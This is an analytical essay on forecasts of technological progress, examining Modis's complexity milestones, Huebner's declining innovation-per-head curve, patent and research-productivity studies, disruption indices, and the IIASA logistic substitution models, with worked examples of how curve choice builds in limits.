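In 2022 Modis suggested that the milestone due in 2033 might be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, counts AI as a milestone that arrived in 2023. This time he left out milestones before the domestication of fire, saying that they hardly affect the fit. He wrote to more than 100 Nobel laureates for help. His data consist of three of the old lists, 25 milestones from ChatGPT that he checked and edited, and one or two suggestions each from four scientists, two of them laureates. These 128 entries form 14 clusters.

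AI has no complexity value yet, so he fitted the bell-shaped curve to the first 13 milestones. The curve peaked at milestone 13.75, or at 13.71 when he used only events that occur at least twice in the data. Milestone 13 is the Internet and milestone 14 is AI, which puts the peak in about 2015. In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) repeats the second fit and expects the next cluster around 2050, probably from bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing. He thinks this cluster will add less complexity than AI but more than the transistor cluster did.

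The table compares the dates that each curve gives for the first three milestones after the Internet.

| Curve | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential in milestone number, 2002 | 2008 | 2015 | 2018 |
| Korotayev's hyperbola | 2012 | 2020 | 2024 |
| Logistic, 2002 fit | 2033 | 2078 | 2146 |
| Logistic, 2025 fit | 2023 (AI, already in the list) | 2050–2052 | 2085–2092 |

If AI in 2023 is the right milestone, the logistic of 2002 came closer than the exponential. It predicted a gap about a third too long, while the exponential predicted one less than half the actual length. But on the 2002 logistic, no gap could be shorter than about 38 years, the gap at the peak of the bell. The gap from the Internet to AI was 28 years, so the first new observation lies about a third above that peak.

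The new fit's ceiling for total complexity is 34 to 41 percent higher than the old one's. The peak moved about 25 years later in the 23 years between the two papers, and both times it fell just before the latest milestone on the list. Modis finds the comparison encouraging, writing that the bell curve has kept its width and that the Internet now falls slightly before the peak instead of at it. A less favorable explanation is the bias that Sandberg and colleagues described, in which early logistic fits tend to place the inflection point at the present.

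His data contain no decline in the rate of milestones. In the 2025 list, each of the 13 gaps is shorter than the one before it, and the last five are 311, 127, 55, 44 and 28 years. The falling side of the bell is therefore entirely extrapolation. The fit bends because the gaps have recently shrunk by less than half each time, so the acceleration has slowed even though the milestones are still getting closer together.

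Modis also compares the bell curve with the yearly growth of world population, which peaked in 1997 according to his logistic fit. The complexity curve peaks about 25 years later, roughly the time a newborn needs to grow up and contribute. He acknowledges that this proves nothing about causes. Using the peak from his 2002 fit instead would put complexity seven years ahead of population growth.

### How much the method builds in

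People remember recent events better than distant ones, and this alone could make milestones appear to crowd toward the present. Modis raised the problem himself in 2012, over his editor's objections, and reprinted the passage in 2025. A woman had told him he should have included Facebook because it was as important as the Internet. He wondered whether people a thousand years from now would know what either was, and wrote that fading memory would be enough to explain the exponential pattern.

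In 2025 he answered that the few most important events should still be remembered. He also argued that the forecasts depend mostly on the six milestones since the Renaissance, a period too short for anyone to have forgotten an event that important.

This addresses forgetting, but people can also overrate events because they are recent. Three of those six milestones fall within the lifetime of people now in their eighties. The three older lists date back to the 2002 study, so unless Modis updated them, AI can have entered the data only through ChatGPT's list or the scientists' suggestions. Modis adds that people recognized most milestones immediately, including the Internet and AI. But his entry for 2023 also includes big data and social media, which were already widespread when he wrote in his 2022 paper that the previous 25 years had brought no milestone.

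He also has discretion over the dates. He dates a milestone by when society began to feel its impact, which for AI could be 2023. Someone who chose 2012, when a neural network won the leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin, would get a gap of 17 years, much closer to the exponential's 13.4 than to the logistic's 38. Older dates have also changed. The domestication of fire is dated to 325,000 years before 2000 in the earlier list and 700,000 in the new one.

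Equal importance is a strong assumption because any error in it directly affects the complexity value. If the transistor cluster were 1.6 times as important as the average milestone, its value would lie on the 2002 exponential, and the advantage of the logistic would largely disappear. That cluster also includes nuclear energy, the structure of DNA, the Second World War, the Cold War and Sputnik. Under Modis's 2002 rule, events that share a date count with their combined importance, so a higher value would be reasonable. Modis defends the assumption as a simplification. He argues that he selected each milestone because it reshaped what came after, so their importance should be broadly comparable, even if not identical.

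The definition of complexity is another problem. Kurzweil objected that some milestones, above all mass extinctions, reduce complexity. Modis replied that extinctions make room for new species, and that by the next milestone the world is more complex than before the catastrophe. This may be true, but his formula cannot test it, because it assigns a high value to any event soon followed by another, whether the first event built something or destroyed it.

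Modis also offers a physical reason to expect a bell curve. When cream mixes into coffee, entropy, a measure of disorder, rises throughout. Complexity is low at first, when the cream floats on top, highest while the two swirl together, and low again once the mixture is uniform. Modis defines complexity as the rate at which entropy grows, so an S-curve in entropy implies a bell curve in complexity. However, the coffee is a closed system, and he describes the world of the milestones as open. In 2025 Modis added that the relation cannot hold rigorously in all cases. Even where it holds, it implies only that complexity eventually falls. The date of the peak still has to come from the milestones, and Modis now calls that method a heuristic indicator instead of a precise measure.

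The choice of axis also excluded a frequency of milestones that grows exponentially in calendar time. Between the Industrial Revolution and AI, the 2025 dates leave gaps of 127, 55, 44 and 28 years. An exponential drawn through the first and last gaps doubles the frequency every 104 years and gives 54 and 38 years for the middle two. Modis's reported constants for his bell give 139, 71, 41 and 28. The exponential fails for earlier centuries, and four gaps are far too few to establish any curve. But it matches the last 250 years about as well as the bell does, and it has no peak and never reaches infinity. It puts the next milestone in 2046, too close to Modis's 2050 to distinguish the two curves. They differ clearly only on the following milestone, which the exponential puts in 2066 and the bell in 2085 or later.

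## Counts of innovations per head and the claimed peak of 1873

Modis fitted his curves to fewer than thirty milestones, which he had to choose and date himself. Huebner (2005), in *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation*, instead used a published list, *The History of Science and Technology* by Bryan Bunch and Alexander Hellemans. The book records 8,583 important events, and Huebner used the 7,198 that followed the Dark Ages. He divided the number of events per year by the world's population and called the result the rate of innovation.

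The rate of innovation per head was highest in the 1840s, a decade without major wars. It dipped during both world wars and declined over the twentieth century, despite better education and the invention of the computer. By 2005 it was about seven events a year per billion people, the same as in 1600, according to *Entering a dark age of innovation* (Adler, 2005) in New Scientist.

Huebner reasoned that if technology had no limit, each invention would give people more to build on, and the rate of innovation per person would rise exponentially. If it had a limit, the rate would rise and then fall in a bell shape, as the slope of an S-curve does. He had an economic limit in mind. Engineers could dig a canal across the United States from the Atlantic to the Pacific, but it would never pay. He expected technology to reach this kind of limit long before any physical limit.

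### How the curve produces a limit

The world's population grew throughout the period, so Huebner adjusted the bell curve for it. His equation is

r = k₁·P^k₂·e^(−k₃·[P^k₂·(t − μ)]²),

where r is the number of events per year per billion people, P is the population in billions and t is the year. With a constant population this is an ordinary bell curve centered on the year μ. A larger population makes the bell higher and narrower. Fitted to the yearly data from 1453 to 2003, the constants are k₁ = 15.11, k₂ = 0.3078, k₃ = 0.00001732 and μ = 1832. Population growth moves the peak of the fitted curve from 1832 to 1873.

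Multiplying r by P gives the number of events per year for the whole world. Huebner integrated this product over all time, past and future, and called the total the economic limit of technology. The level of technology in a given year is the share of the total reached by then, which is 85 percent in 2004, 90 percent in 2018 and 95 percent in 2038. He also calculated that in 2024 the rate per billion people would fall below three events a year, the highest rate of the Dark Ages.

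The existence of a limit follows from the choice of curve, because the area under a bell curve is finite whatever the data. If the population levels off at around 9.5 billion, Huebner's constants imply that roughly 1,300 further important events will occur after 2004 in the entire future of humanity. A constant rate of 34 events a year, the curve's value for 2004, would differ from this projection only after the data end, but it would pass 1,300 by about 2042 and continue without limit.

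The equation also makes the ceiling depend on population. For any constant population, integrating r over all time gives about 6,400 events per billion people, so a world of two billion would have twice as much technology to discover as a world of one billion. An economic limit might rise with the number of customers, but Huebner gives no argument for that, and a fixed stock of possible inventions would not depend on population.

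Huebner compared the level of technology with an exponential growing by 0.7 percent a year, which he had fitted to the years 1453 to 1873 and extended forward. In 2004 the exponential reaches 90 percent of his limit, while the bell-shaped model reaches 85 percent. The world's stock of innovations was therefore only about 6 percent below its old exponential trend 131 years after the claimed peak. Huebner recognized that population growth had kept the total rising this way.

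### Fewer per head, more in total

Huebner states that the twentieth century produced more innovations than the nineteenth, and that the rate per head fell only because population grew by a larger factor. The table shows what his fitted curve implies for both quantities.

| Year | Population (billions) | Events per year per billion people | Events per year worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1873 | 1.3 | 15.9 | 21 |
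| 1900 | 1.6 | 15.7 | 26 |
| 1950 | 2.6 | 13.1 | 34 |
| 1980 | 4.5 | 9.2 | 41 |
| 2004 | 6.4 | 5.4 | 34 |
| 2024 | 8.0 | 2.9 | 23 |

The worldwide number of innovations a year doubled in the century after the rate per head peaked in 1873. Even in 2024, when the curve puts the rate per head back at its Dark Ages level, it gives slightly more innovations a year than in 1873. The total peaks around 1980, close to the 1990 peak that Modis found in milestones he had not divided by population. Both peaks fall near the end of the data, where early fits of S-curves tend to put them.

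Forecasts of a singularity concern the total number of innovations. People can share an invention without using it up, so the pace of change depends on how many inventions appear, regardless of how many people it took to make them. A fall in innovations per head therefore doesn't contradict Kurzweil's forecast.

The totals are a greater problem for Kurzweil. If the list is a fair measure, the world's output of innovations took about a century to double and then began to fall. If output had doubled every decade, as he forecasts the pace will this century, it would have grown more than a thousandfold between 1873 and 1980. The list shows no such acceleration even before 1873.

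### Whether the list is a fair measure

Kurzweil told New Scientist that Huebner's 7,000 events were an arbitrary list with no basis as a measure of innovation. The same complaint would apply to Kurzweil's own milestone chart in *The Singularity Is Near*, published that year. Eric Drexler, who developed some of the main ideas of nanotechnology, suggested tracking capabilities such as the speed of transport, the capacity of data channels and the cost of computation. He said only some of these had grown exponentially. He also expected nanotechnology alone to overshoot Huebner's curve.

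Other lists agree with Huebner's. The Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* describes a 2012 comparison by a researcher named Woodley, who found that Huebner's index correlated at 0.865 with one based on Charles Murray's book *Human Accomplishment* and at 0.853 with one drawn from Isaac Asimov's chronology of science. The decline is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of two compilers. But historians share habits of judgment, and indices that rise and fall over the same centuries will correlate highly even if their peaks differ in height.

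The Asimov-based index and Huebner's curve may also differ on total innovation. On the Asimov-based index, the rate per head fell roughly fivefold in a century while population rose nearly fourfold, so total innovation would have shrunk by about a fifth. On Huebner's curve, the total grew over most of the twentieth century.

John Smart, president of the Acceleration Studies Foundation, accepted Huebner's finding but attributed it to progress increasingly taking place inside machines, where people no longer notice it. Designing and building a modern car involves a vast amount of computation that nobody records as an invention. Bailey (2005) pointed out in *Creative Accounting* that the list may count the automobile as one major innovation, even though a Toyota Prius has very different technology under its hood from a Model T.

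Huebner answered that it makes no difference whether people or machines innovate. He said that a development is probably minor if chroniclers of technology don't notice it. That second argument works for a single small improvement but not for a long series of them. Each reduction in transistor size might be too small for a chronicle, but together they made computing cheap enough to change most industries. A count of events can therefore peak while the listed technologies keep improving.

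In his paper, Huebner argued that the bias is in the opposite direction, because recent entries include many minor improvements. Bunch and Hellemans list 37 events involving space shuttle missions between 1981 and 2003, and he thought that only the first demonstrated new technology. Those 37 are about 4 percent of the events his curve gives for the same years, so removing them would steepen the decline only slightly. The argument also weakens his method, because he had defended using a subjective list by saying that its compilers applied the same standard throughout, and here he suggests that they relaxed it for recent decades.

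He defended the divisor in a similar way. World income per head grew 9.6-fold in the twentieth century, while population grew 3.8-fold, so dividing innovations by income per head would make the fall 2.55 times as large. Dividing by education spending per head would probably give a steep decline too. Such ratios show that each innovation has become more expensive, not that fewer are being made.

Huebner compared technology to a tree whose trunk and main branches are fields such as transport and energy. He told Adler he felt that people had found most of the main branches and were now filling in twigs and leaves. The count cannot confirm this because it gives every event the same weight.

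### Who innovates, and what they want

The makeup of the population in the denominator has also changed. *Discussion of Huebner Article* (Modis, 2005) described Huebner's claim as a decline in the share of the world's population that produces innovations. That share can fall even if technology is not nearing a limit, for instance if population grows fastest in countries too poor to pay for research. Huebner acknowledged the problem. Woodley tried to correct for it by dividing the event counts from the same list by the population of developed countries only, and the result still correlated well with Huebner's index.

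Smart's review of the paper suggested a limit on demand. In a passage that stbalbach (2005) quotes in *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation*, a post on the discussion site MetaFilter, Smart writes that human innovation levels off as incomes rise, because people whose material needs are met care less about technology and more about personal growth. Smart adds that people with enough housing and transport now pursue innovations in entertainment, status and social life, which are hard to count. If so, the list could show a decline even though nothing had become harder to invent.

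Modis's position was between those of Huebner and the exponential forecasters. He told Adler that as much change lay ahead as behind, whereas in Huebner's model only 15 percent of the total lay ahead. Relative to past change, Modis's bell curve therefore left more than five times as much still to come as Huebner's.

### What became of the patent curve

Huebner also divided the number of patents granted to US residents by the US population, so that his result would not depend on subjective lists of innovations or the populations of poor countries. This rate peaked in 1916. He judged its history to be closer to a bell curve than an exponential, though he noted an upswing in the 1990s. According to Bailey, the rate had halved by 1985 and returned to 75 percent of its peak by 1999. Smart added more recent data and got 95 percent of the peak.

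The number of US patents per resident later rose well above the old peak. The US Patent and Trademark Office counted about 84,000 utility patents of US origin in 1999, or 300 per million residents. If that was 75 percent of the peak, the peak was about 400 per million. In 2019 the office counted about 167,000, or roughly 510 per million.

A single bell curve no longer describes this series. The 2015 paper *Knowledge-generating Efficiency in Innovation Systems* describes US patents per head with separate straight lines for 1840–1945, 1945–1980, 1979–2006 and the years from 2006. The blog post *Patents Measure U.S. Productivity* (2011) splits the history into several bell curves, the main one peaking in 1914, and predicts a dramatic decline within 20 to 30 years unless a new cycle begins. But adding a bell curve for every upswing could fit almost any history, and the predicted decline assumes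 that no further curve will be needed.

More patents don't necessarily mean more innovation, because patent law has changed a good deal since 1790 and a patent may protect something trivial. But the same reservations apply to the decline after 1916, so the patent series no longer supports the claim that innovation has a limit.

Researchers can separate important patents from trivial ones by comparing their texts. A patent scores highly if its wording differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones, which suggests that others built on it. *Which Revolution Is More Historic* (Andrews, 2017) described such an analysis of 200 years of patents. It found several bursts of invention, and those of the 1800s had a greater social impact than the others. This agrees with Huebner's view that the nineteenth century was exceptionally inventive, but his model has a single rise and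 fall rather than several bursts.

His projections for the world are harder to check than the patent curve. Nobody can observe whether technology reached 90 percent of its limit in 2018, because the limit exists only as the area under his fitted curve. His projection of fewer than three important events per billion people in 2024, or fewer than about 24 in total, is testable in principle. However, his data stop in 2003, and a test would need a list extended to 2024 by the same standard, because the count depends mostly on which events the compiler considers important.

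### Output per researcher

Most people do no research, so events per inhabitant is a crude measure of how hard innovation has become. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb counted researchers instead. They define research productivity as the growth rate of a technology or an economy divided by the number of researchers working on it. *The Innovation Paradox* (2023) summarizes their finding as a decline in research productivity in semiconductors, crops and health. Bloom and his colleagues calculated that doubling the number of transistors on a computer chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

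The number of transistors on a chip kept growing exponentially throughout that period because an 18-fold rise in the number of researchers offset an 18-fold fall in research productivity. So a curve doesn't have to flatten when productivity falls, as long as the supply of researchers keeps rising.

Measuring research productivity by percentage growth affects the result. Suppose ten researchers add 10 units a year to a technology that stands at 100, and still add 10 units a year when it stands at 200. Each contributes as much as before, but growth has dropped from 10 to 5 percent, so measured research productivity has halved. Percentage growth is the right measure for exponential forecasts, because exponential growth requires ever larger absolute gains. But a decline in it does not show that researchers have become less capable or that ideas are close to running out.

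According to Webster (2017), who directed a center for innovation research at Swinburne University in Australia, the pattern surprises economists. A proven idea can spread through the whole production system, so they expect more researchers to make productivity grow faster. Growth has instead been low or declining since the 1940s. She urged readers to take the result seriously but not simplistically. The evidence varies by field. The OECD's *Are ideas getting harder to find?* includes chapters on declining research efficiency in Japan and in drug development, but also one on computer systems, where innovation remains rapid.

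*The Ultimate Resource is Peaking* (Kenny, 2023) focuses mainly on the supply of researchers. Kenny, an economist at the Center for Global Development, argues that the world is producing fewer potential innovators just as each one appears to achieve less, and he places technology near the top of an S-curve. He expects progress to slow considerably but not to stop as long as there are people. He attributes the slowdown to a shortage of innovators rather than of things to invent, which was Huebner's explanation. Kenny cautions that patents and economic productivity measure only part of technology.

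### Papers and patents that displace earlier work

Citations allow researchers to measure something closer to Huebner's distinction between branches and twigs. In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk analyzed 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents from 1945 to 2010 and found that both had become less disruptive. A disruptive work displaces what came before it, so later authors cite it without citing its predecessors. Their index is

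CD = (a − b)/(a + b + c).

Here a is the number of later works that cite the paper but none of its references, b is the number that cite both, and c is the number that cite only the references. The index runs from −1 to 1. A paper with a = 10, b = 5 and c = 85 scores 0.05, which is about average.

If a database has lost a paper's reference list, b and c are zero, and any later citation gives the paper the maximum score of 1, which classifies it as perfectly disruptive. Holst and colleagues argued in 2024 that this explains the trend, because such records become rarer over time. They checked 100 papers that their database listed as having no references and found that 93 did have some.

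Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied by removing all papers without references from that database. Average disruptiveness still fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. They also repeated their critics' regression, which adjusts for such papers, on their own data. The index fell by 0.082 for papers, nearly the difference between an average paper (0.040) and a Nobel-winning one (0.131). For patents, it fell by 0.155 between 1980 and 2010.

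They then traced much of the problem to their critics' choice of data. About 20 percent of the matched records were not research, including editorials, obituaries, Dr. Seuss books and 456 *For Dummies* guides. Of the 100 papers Holst and colleagues had checked, 48 were also in the database used for the original study, and 45 of those had their references recorded correctly.

Given the reply, missing references probably don't explain the whole decline, but they may explain a good part of it. In the regression tables of the 2021 preprint *The decline of disruptive science and technology*, the index for papers was already 0.15 to 0.17 lower in 1960 than in 1945. After the adjustment, the fall over the entire period to 2010 was about half as large.

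Measures that use no citations also show a decline. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies, most of which report a decline. In one study of the wording of US patents, average disruptive potential fell to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. Others found declines in the design of cars and mobile phones. All three people who wrote the 2023 paper also worked on this one. Many of the studies draw on the same few databases, so the 105 results are far from independent.

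In a study of 7.8 million papers from 1995 to 2015, Petersen and colleagues found that the decline shrank to the level of noise after they controlled for other changes. Wu and colleagues object that the steepest fall came before 1990. If that is right, the decline had mostly ended decades ago, and extending it into the future would be a mistake.

Another study in the inventory covers 41 million papers. The share with a positive disruption score fell from nearly 50 percent in 1965 to under 20 percent in 2020, but the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same. Here too, the total did not follow the same trend as the ratio. A steady number of major advances each year doesn't suggest an approaching limit, but it also doesn't support Kurzweil's claim that fundamental changes of approach come faster every decade.

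A less disruptive paper does not necessarily contribute less to growth. The disruption measure is designed to give low scores to work that builds on its predecessors, and Kurzweil assumes in his law of accelerating returns that each stage builds on the last.

### A limit of the human brain

Huebner also suggested that the limit in his data might lie in the human brain, which now receives far more information than it can process. Several later findings fit this reading. In 2009 the economist Benjamin Jones found that inventors' age at their first invention had risen, which suggests that they need longer to learn what is already known. In 2017 Luo and Wood found fewer patents per inventor. Kenny contrasts the stirrup, which required some knowledge of horses, leather and ironwork, with the Covid-19 vaccine, which required doctoral-level knowledge of RNA and much else. One person can no longer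 learn enough to reach the frontier, so innovation depends on collaboration, which has drawbacks of its own.

A count of events per head cannot distinguish between the two interpretations, because the rate would fall whether inventions were running out or people were struggling to find them. If the brain is what holds innovation back, Huebner's figure of 85 percent describes how far unaided people can go and does not limit what machines could do. Among the inventions that might raise the rate again, he listed tools that filter information, improvements to the brain, genetically engineered intelligent organisms and artificial intelligence. An AI system that made important discoveries would add to his count of events without adding to the population he divides by.

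## The IIASA school and its method of logistic substitution

Huebner and Modis both assumed that technology as a whole follows an S-curve. Much of the support for that assumption comes from studies of markets in which a new product takes customers from an old one. In the 1970s and 1980s, researchers at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), near Vienna, developed these studies into a forecasting method and then into a theory of how societies change. In 2012, Modis cited the tradition's founding paper as an application of the natural law that, in his view, rules out a singularity.

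### Two competitors and a straight line

That paper is by Fisher and Pry (1971), in *A simple substitution model of technological change*. They treated a technical advance as a contest between an old and a new way of meeting the same need. Let f be the new product's share of the market. They assumed that its percentage growth rate is proportional to the share the old product still holds:

(1/f)·df/dt = α·(1 − f).

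This is the logistic equation with a ceiling of 1, or 100 percent. Its solution can be written as

ln(f/(1 − f)) = αt + β.

The left side is the logarithm of the ratio between the new share and the old one. Plotted against time, it gives a straight line with slope α and height β at time zero. These two constants determine the future course of the substitution, so two readings are enough for a forecast.

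Suppose a new product has 2 percent of the market in year 0 and 10 percent in year 10. The ratios are 0.0204 and 0.111, and their logarithms are −3.89 and −2.20. The line has risen by 1.69 in ten years, so α is 0.169. At a share of 50 percent the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the line has to rise by another 2.20, which takes 13 years. The forecast is 50 percent in year 23, 90 percent in year 36 and 98 percent in year 46. A small error in the data has a limited effect on the forecast. If the first reading should have been 2.5 percent, the 50 percent date moves to year 25.

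Fisher and Pry claimed that once a new product has a few percent of the market, its share will follow this line until it has replaced the old product. Their examples included open-hearth steel replacing Bessemer steel and water-based paints replacing oil-based ones. The line also fitted the spread of the basic oxygen furnace, a later steelmaking method, in Japan, the United States, West Germany and the Soviet Union.

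### Several competitors at once

Cesare Marchetti, an Italian physicist at IIASA, applied the method to energy. His *Primary Energy Substitution Models* (1975) proposed that wood, coal, oil and gas compete for a market like different brands of soap. But three or four energy sources usually compete at once, and their shares cannot all follow logistic curves because they must add up to 100 percent.

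Marchetti and Nakicenovic (1979), in *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model*, solved this by dividing the path of each technology's share into three phases: logistic growth, non-logistic saturation, and logistic decline. Only one technology is in the saturation phase at any time. Nakicenovic (1979) turned the procedure into a computer program in *Software Package for the Logistic Substitution Model*. The procedure runs as follows.

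1. Convert the amounts consumed into market shares, and rank the technologies from oldest to youngest.
2. For each technology, fit a straight line to ln(f/(1 − f)) over the years when its share rose or fell logistically. This gives its α and β.
3. Find the oldest technology whose share is still rising. This is the saturating technology.
4. Calculate every other share from its own line, and give the saturating technology whatever is left of the 100 percent.
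5. Follow y = ln(f/(1 − f)) for the saturating technology as it peaks and turns down. Its saturation phase ends when y″/y′, the curvature relative to the slope, reaches a minimum, because the decline is then closest to a straight line.
6. Extend its decline from that date as a straight line with the slope it has reached. The next-oldest technology becomes the saturating one. Repeat from step 4 until the youngest technology saturates or the forecast period ends.

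The table shows step 4 for three imaginary technologies. The logarithm for the oldest falls by 0.05 a year, the logarithm for the newest rises by 0.05 a year, and the middle technology has the remaining market share.

| Year | Oldest (%) | Middle (%) | Newest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 48 | 2 |
| 20 | 27 | 68 | 5 |
| 40 | 12 | 75 | 13 |
| 60 | 5 | 66 | 29 |
| 80 | 2 | 45 | 53 |
| 100 | 1 | 24 | 75 |

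The middle technology peaks at 75 percent, although nothing about the technology itself sets that limit. If the newest technology had started 20 years earlier, the peak would have been 62 percent. So even in a market, 100 percent is only an upper bound, and the peak depends on when the next competitor arrives. Marchetti and Nakicenovic acknowledged that their model cannot predict such arrivals. When Marchetti ran his 1975 version of the model for the United States without any new energy sources, natural gas eventually supplied all the country's energy, a result he called absurd.

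The rules also produce some of the conclusions. Marchetti and Nakicenovic found it "refreshing, if unexpected" that faster growth of nuclear power would leave fuels already in decline unaffected, although they had assumed from the start that new technologies do not affect declining ones.

### From energy to society

Marchetti and Nakicenovic tried the method on about 300 cases and reported consistently good fits. In the world data, which run from 1860 to 1974, a new energy source took about 100 years to go from 1 to 50 percent of the market. This took about 50 years in France, and about 25 for oil in West Germany. Wars, depressions and price jumps seemed to disturb the curves only briefly, as if the system had "a schedule, a will, and a clock". Curves fitted only to data from 1900 to 1920 stayed close to the actual shares for the next half century. Terneus Escudero, Coppola and Marschoff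 later found larger departures in more recent decades (*Technology substitution in the energy market*).

*Society as a Learning System* (Marchetti, 1980) applied the logistic curve well beyond markets. A child's vocabulary, measured as a fraction of 2,500 common words, followed a logistic curve. So did the discovery of about 50 chemical elements between 1750 and 1850, and the efficiency of steam engines and lamps. Marchetti concluded that society as a whole learns the way a child does.

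Marchetti then used a book by Gerhard Mensch that lists basic innovations (those that start a new industry) and dates the invention behind each. The innovations fell into three waves, and within each wave the cumulative percentage followed a logistic curve. He extended the pattern to a fourth wave.

| | First wave | Second wave | Third wave | Fourth wave (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint of inventions | 1775 | 1833 | 1905 | 1968 |
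| Midpoint of innovations | 1828 | 1880 | 1937 | 1992 |
| Years from 10 to 90 percent of innovations | 47 | 33 | 23 | 16 |
| Innovations listed | 21 | 49 | 41 | about 100 |

The waves stay about 55 years apart, but each is shorter than the one before by a factor of about 1.4, so the pace of innovation within a wave roughly doubles each century. Kurzweil, by contrast, expects the pace of progress to double every decade. The number of innovations in a wave follows no evident rule, and the percentages can be calculated only once the wave is over. Marchetti called his figure of 100 new industries for the fourth wave a personal projection.

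Marchetti (1983), in *On a Fifty Years Pulsation in Human Affairs*, found a similar rhythm in transport. He dated the midpoint of growth to around 1835 for American canals, 1890 for railways, 1945 for paved roads and about 1995 for airways. He admitted that the data for canals and airways were very incomplete. The opening dates of the world's first metro lines also fell into clusters 54 years apart, although the first cluster contained only London and New York.

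If infrastructure follows a timetable of this kind, governments have little influence over it. Marchetti described decision makers as people who cut the ribbon and give the speech. He held that prices, too, are effects of the substitution process rather than causes. He also did not think substitution depends much on how much of a fuel is left. Coal's share of the American market began to fall around the First World War, when the country still had practically unlimited reserves.

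Marchetti and Nakicenovic were more cautious in the 1979 report, where they wrote that no technology can start without outside money and that the size of this first investment can considerably speed up or delay what follows. Governments often provide that money, as they did for nuclear power.

### A law or a convenient curve

Some mechanisms produce logistic curves. If people adopt a product after meeting someone who has it, and everyone mixes freely, the rate of new adoptions is proportional to f·(1 − f), where f is the fraction of people who have it, because adoptions depend on how often those who have it meet those who don't. Marchetti's preferred mechanism was learning, which he described as a random search. But a purely random search makes its fastest progress at the start, when most items are undiscovered. To get an S-curve, one has to assume that each discovery helps with the next.

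Marchetti and Nakicenovic cite the economist Edwin Mansfield, whose 1961 study of 12 industrial innovations found that firms adopted them faster when the profit was higher and the required investment smaller. Their colleague Václav Peterka later derived logistic market shares from competition between industries whose productivity differs by a constant amount.

Marchetti did not think the method needed any of this. In 1975 he wrote that "laws work or don't work", and compared his curves to thermodynamics, which physicists could use before they had explained it by the motion of molecules. The comparison helps explain why the approach appealed to physicists. But if forecasters don't know the mechanism behind a rule, they can't tell under what conditions it will fail. If they knew that the rule came from contact between people, for instance, they could expect it to fail when a government bans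 the product.

The logistic also seems to be partly a convenience. Marchetti and Nakicenovic chose it over other S-curves because its constants are easy to estimate and interpret. They also set aside the first 2 or 3 percent of market penetration, where growth is often unusually fast, though for natural gas the fast growth could last up to 10 percent. When the French data showed a kink at the Second World War, they proposed leaving out the five years of occupation so that the data would fit again. Each adjustment may be reasonable, but together they make a good fit easier to obtain.

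In *Technological Learning, Technological Substitution and Technological Change*, Robinson raised a different objection at IIASA itself. Technologies often depend on one another, and she argued that this dependence is probably as important as competition between them. More cars, for example, mean more demand for roads and oil.

In his 2007 article on the strengths and weaknesses of S-curves, Modis recalled suggesting to Marchetti that anything that grows will fit a logistic. Marchetti agreed, at least for anything whose existence has a beginning and an end. Modis, who by then had fitted some 15,000 to 20,000 curves, thought a natural law required a "species" that can multiply, a niche of limited size and competition for that niche. The species should also stay the same throughout, so he considered the Soviet Union a better candidate than the United States, which immigrants kept changing.

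These conditions leave much to the forecaster's judgment. Modis fitted Microsoft's quarterly revenue in two ways. He reasoned that quarterly revenue should rise to a ceiling if Microsoft is permanent, but that if it is a passing phenomenon, cumulative revenue should reach a ceiling and quarterly revenue should rise and then fall to zero. He favored the second forecast and thought Microsoft might already have earned half the revenue it ever would. Its annual revenue has since more than tripled after inflation.

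Modis also limited his forecasts to "natural circumstances", meaning the kinds of events that occurred during the period covered by the data. New products from competitors count if competitors launched such products in that period, but a nuclear war or another unprecedented event is a valid reason to doubt the forecast. By this standard, a logistic fitted to past technology would not be enough to predict what happens after the first machine that can do research without people, because no such machine existed in the period covered by the data.

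### Why a known ceiling matters

Fisher and Pry could forecast from two readings because they already knew the ceiling, which is 100 percent of the market. For the speed of a computer or the ability of an AI system, the corresponding formula is ln(x/(M − x)), where x is the speed or ability and M is its ceiling, and nobody can calculate it without first choosing M.

Suppose the 2 and 10 in the earlier example are levels of some capability instead of percentages. The table gives the logistic curve through those two readings for each of four possible ceilings.

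| Ceiling | Level in year 20 | Inflection point | Growth still to come after year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | year 10 | 2-fold |
| 100 | 38 | year 23 | 10-fold |
| 1,000 | 48 | year 38 | 100-fold |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | year 82 | 100,000-fold |

All four curves pass through both readings. Accurate readings from before year 10 could rule out the ceiling of 20 but would barely distinguish the last two curves, because a ceiling far above the early readings has little effect on early growth.

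Some measures of capability have a known limit. Marchetti could plot the efficiency of engines and lamps because thermodynamics sets a maximum of 100 percent. But that maximum applies to the efficiency of a single machine and does not limit how powerful machines become or how many of them people build. In his other examples, the ceiling depended on what he chose to count. Children go on learning words after the first 2,500, and the 50 elements were those that chemists could find with the chemical methods of the time. They later found more by other methods.

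A perfect logistic curve in market share does not show that sales are approaching a limit. Suppose sales of an old product grow exponentially at 10 percent a year and sales of a new one at 26.9 percent, both compounded continuously. The ratio of new to old sales then grows at 16.9 percent a year, so its logarithm rises in a straight line. The new product's share follows the curve from the first example, reaching 50 percent in year 23 and 98 percent in year 46, while sales of both products keep growing exponentially.

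The IIASA energy data have a similar structure. Marchetti and Nakicenovic first plotted the amounts of coal, oil and gas that the world consumed, and found no consistent pattern they could describe precisely. The regular curves appeared only when they converted the amounts into shares. Total energy consumption grew by about 2.2 percent a year until the Second World War. If the total grows at that rate, a source whose share rises from 1 to 50 percent in a century increases its output about 440-fold, and its output keeps growing after its share levels off. When Marchetti projected amounts in 1975, he multiplied his S-shaped shares by a total that grew exponentially at 2 percent a year.

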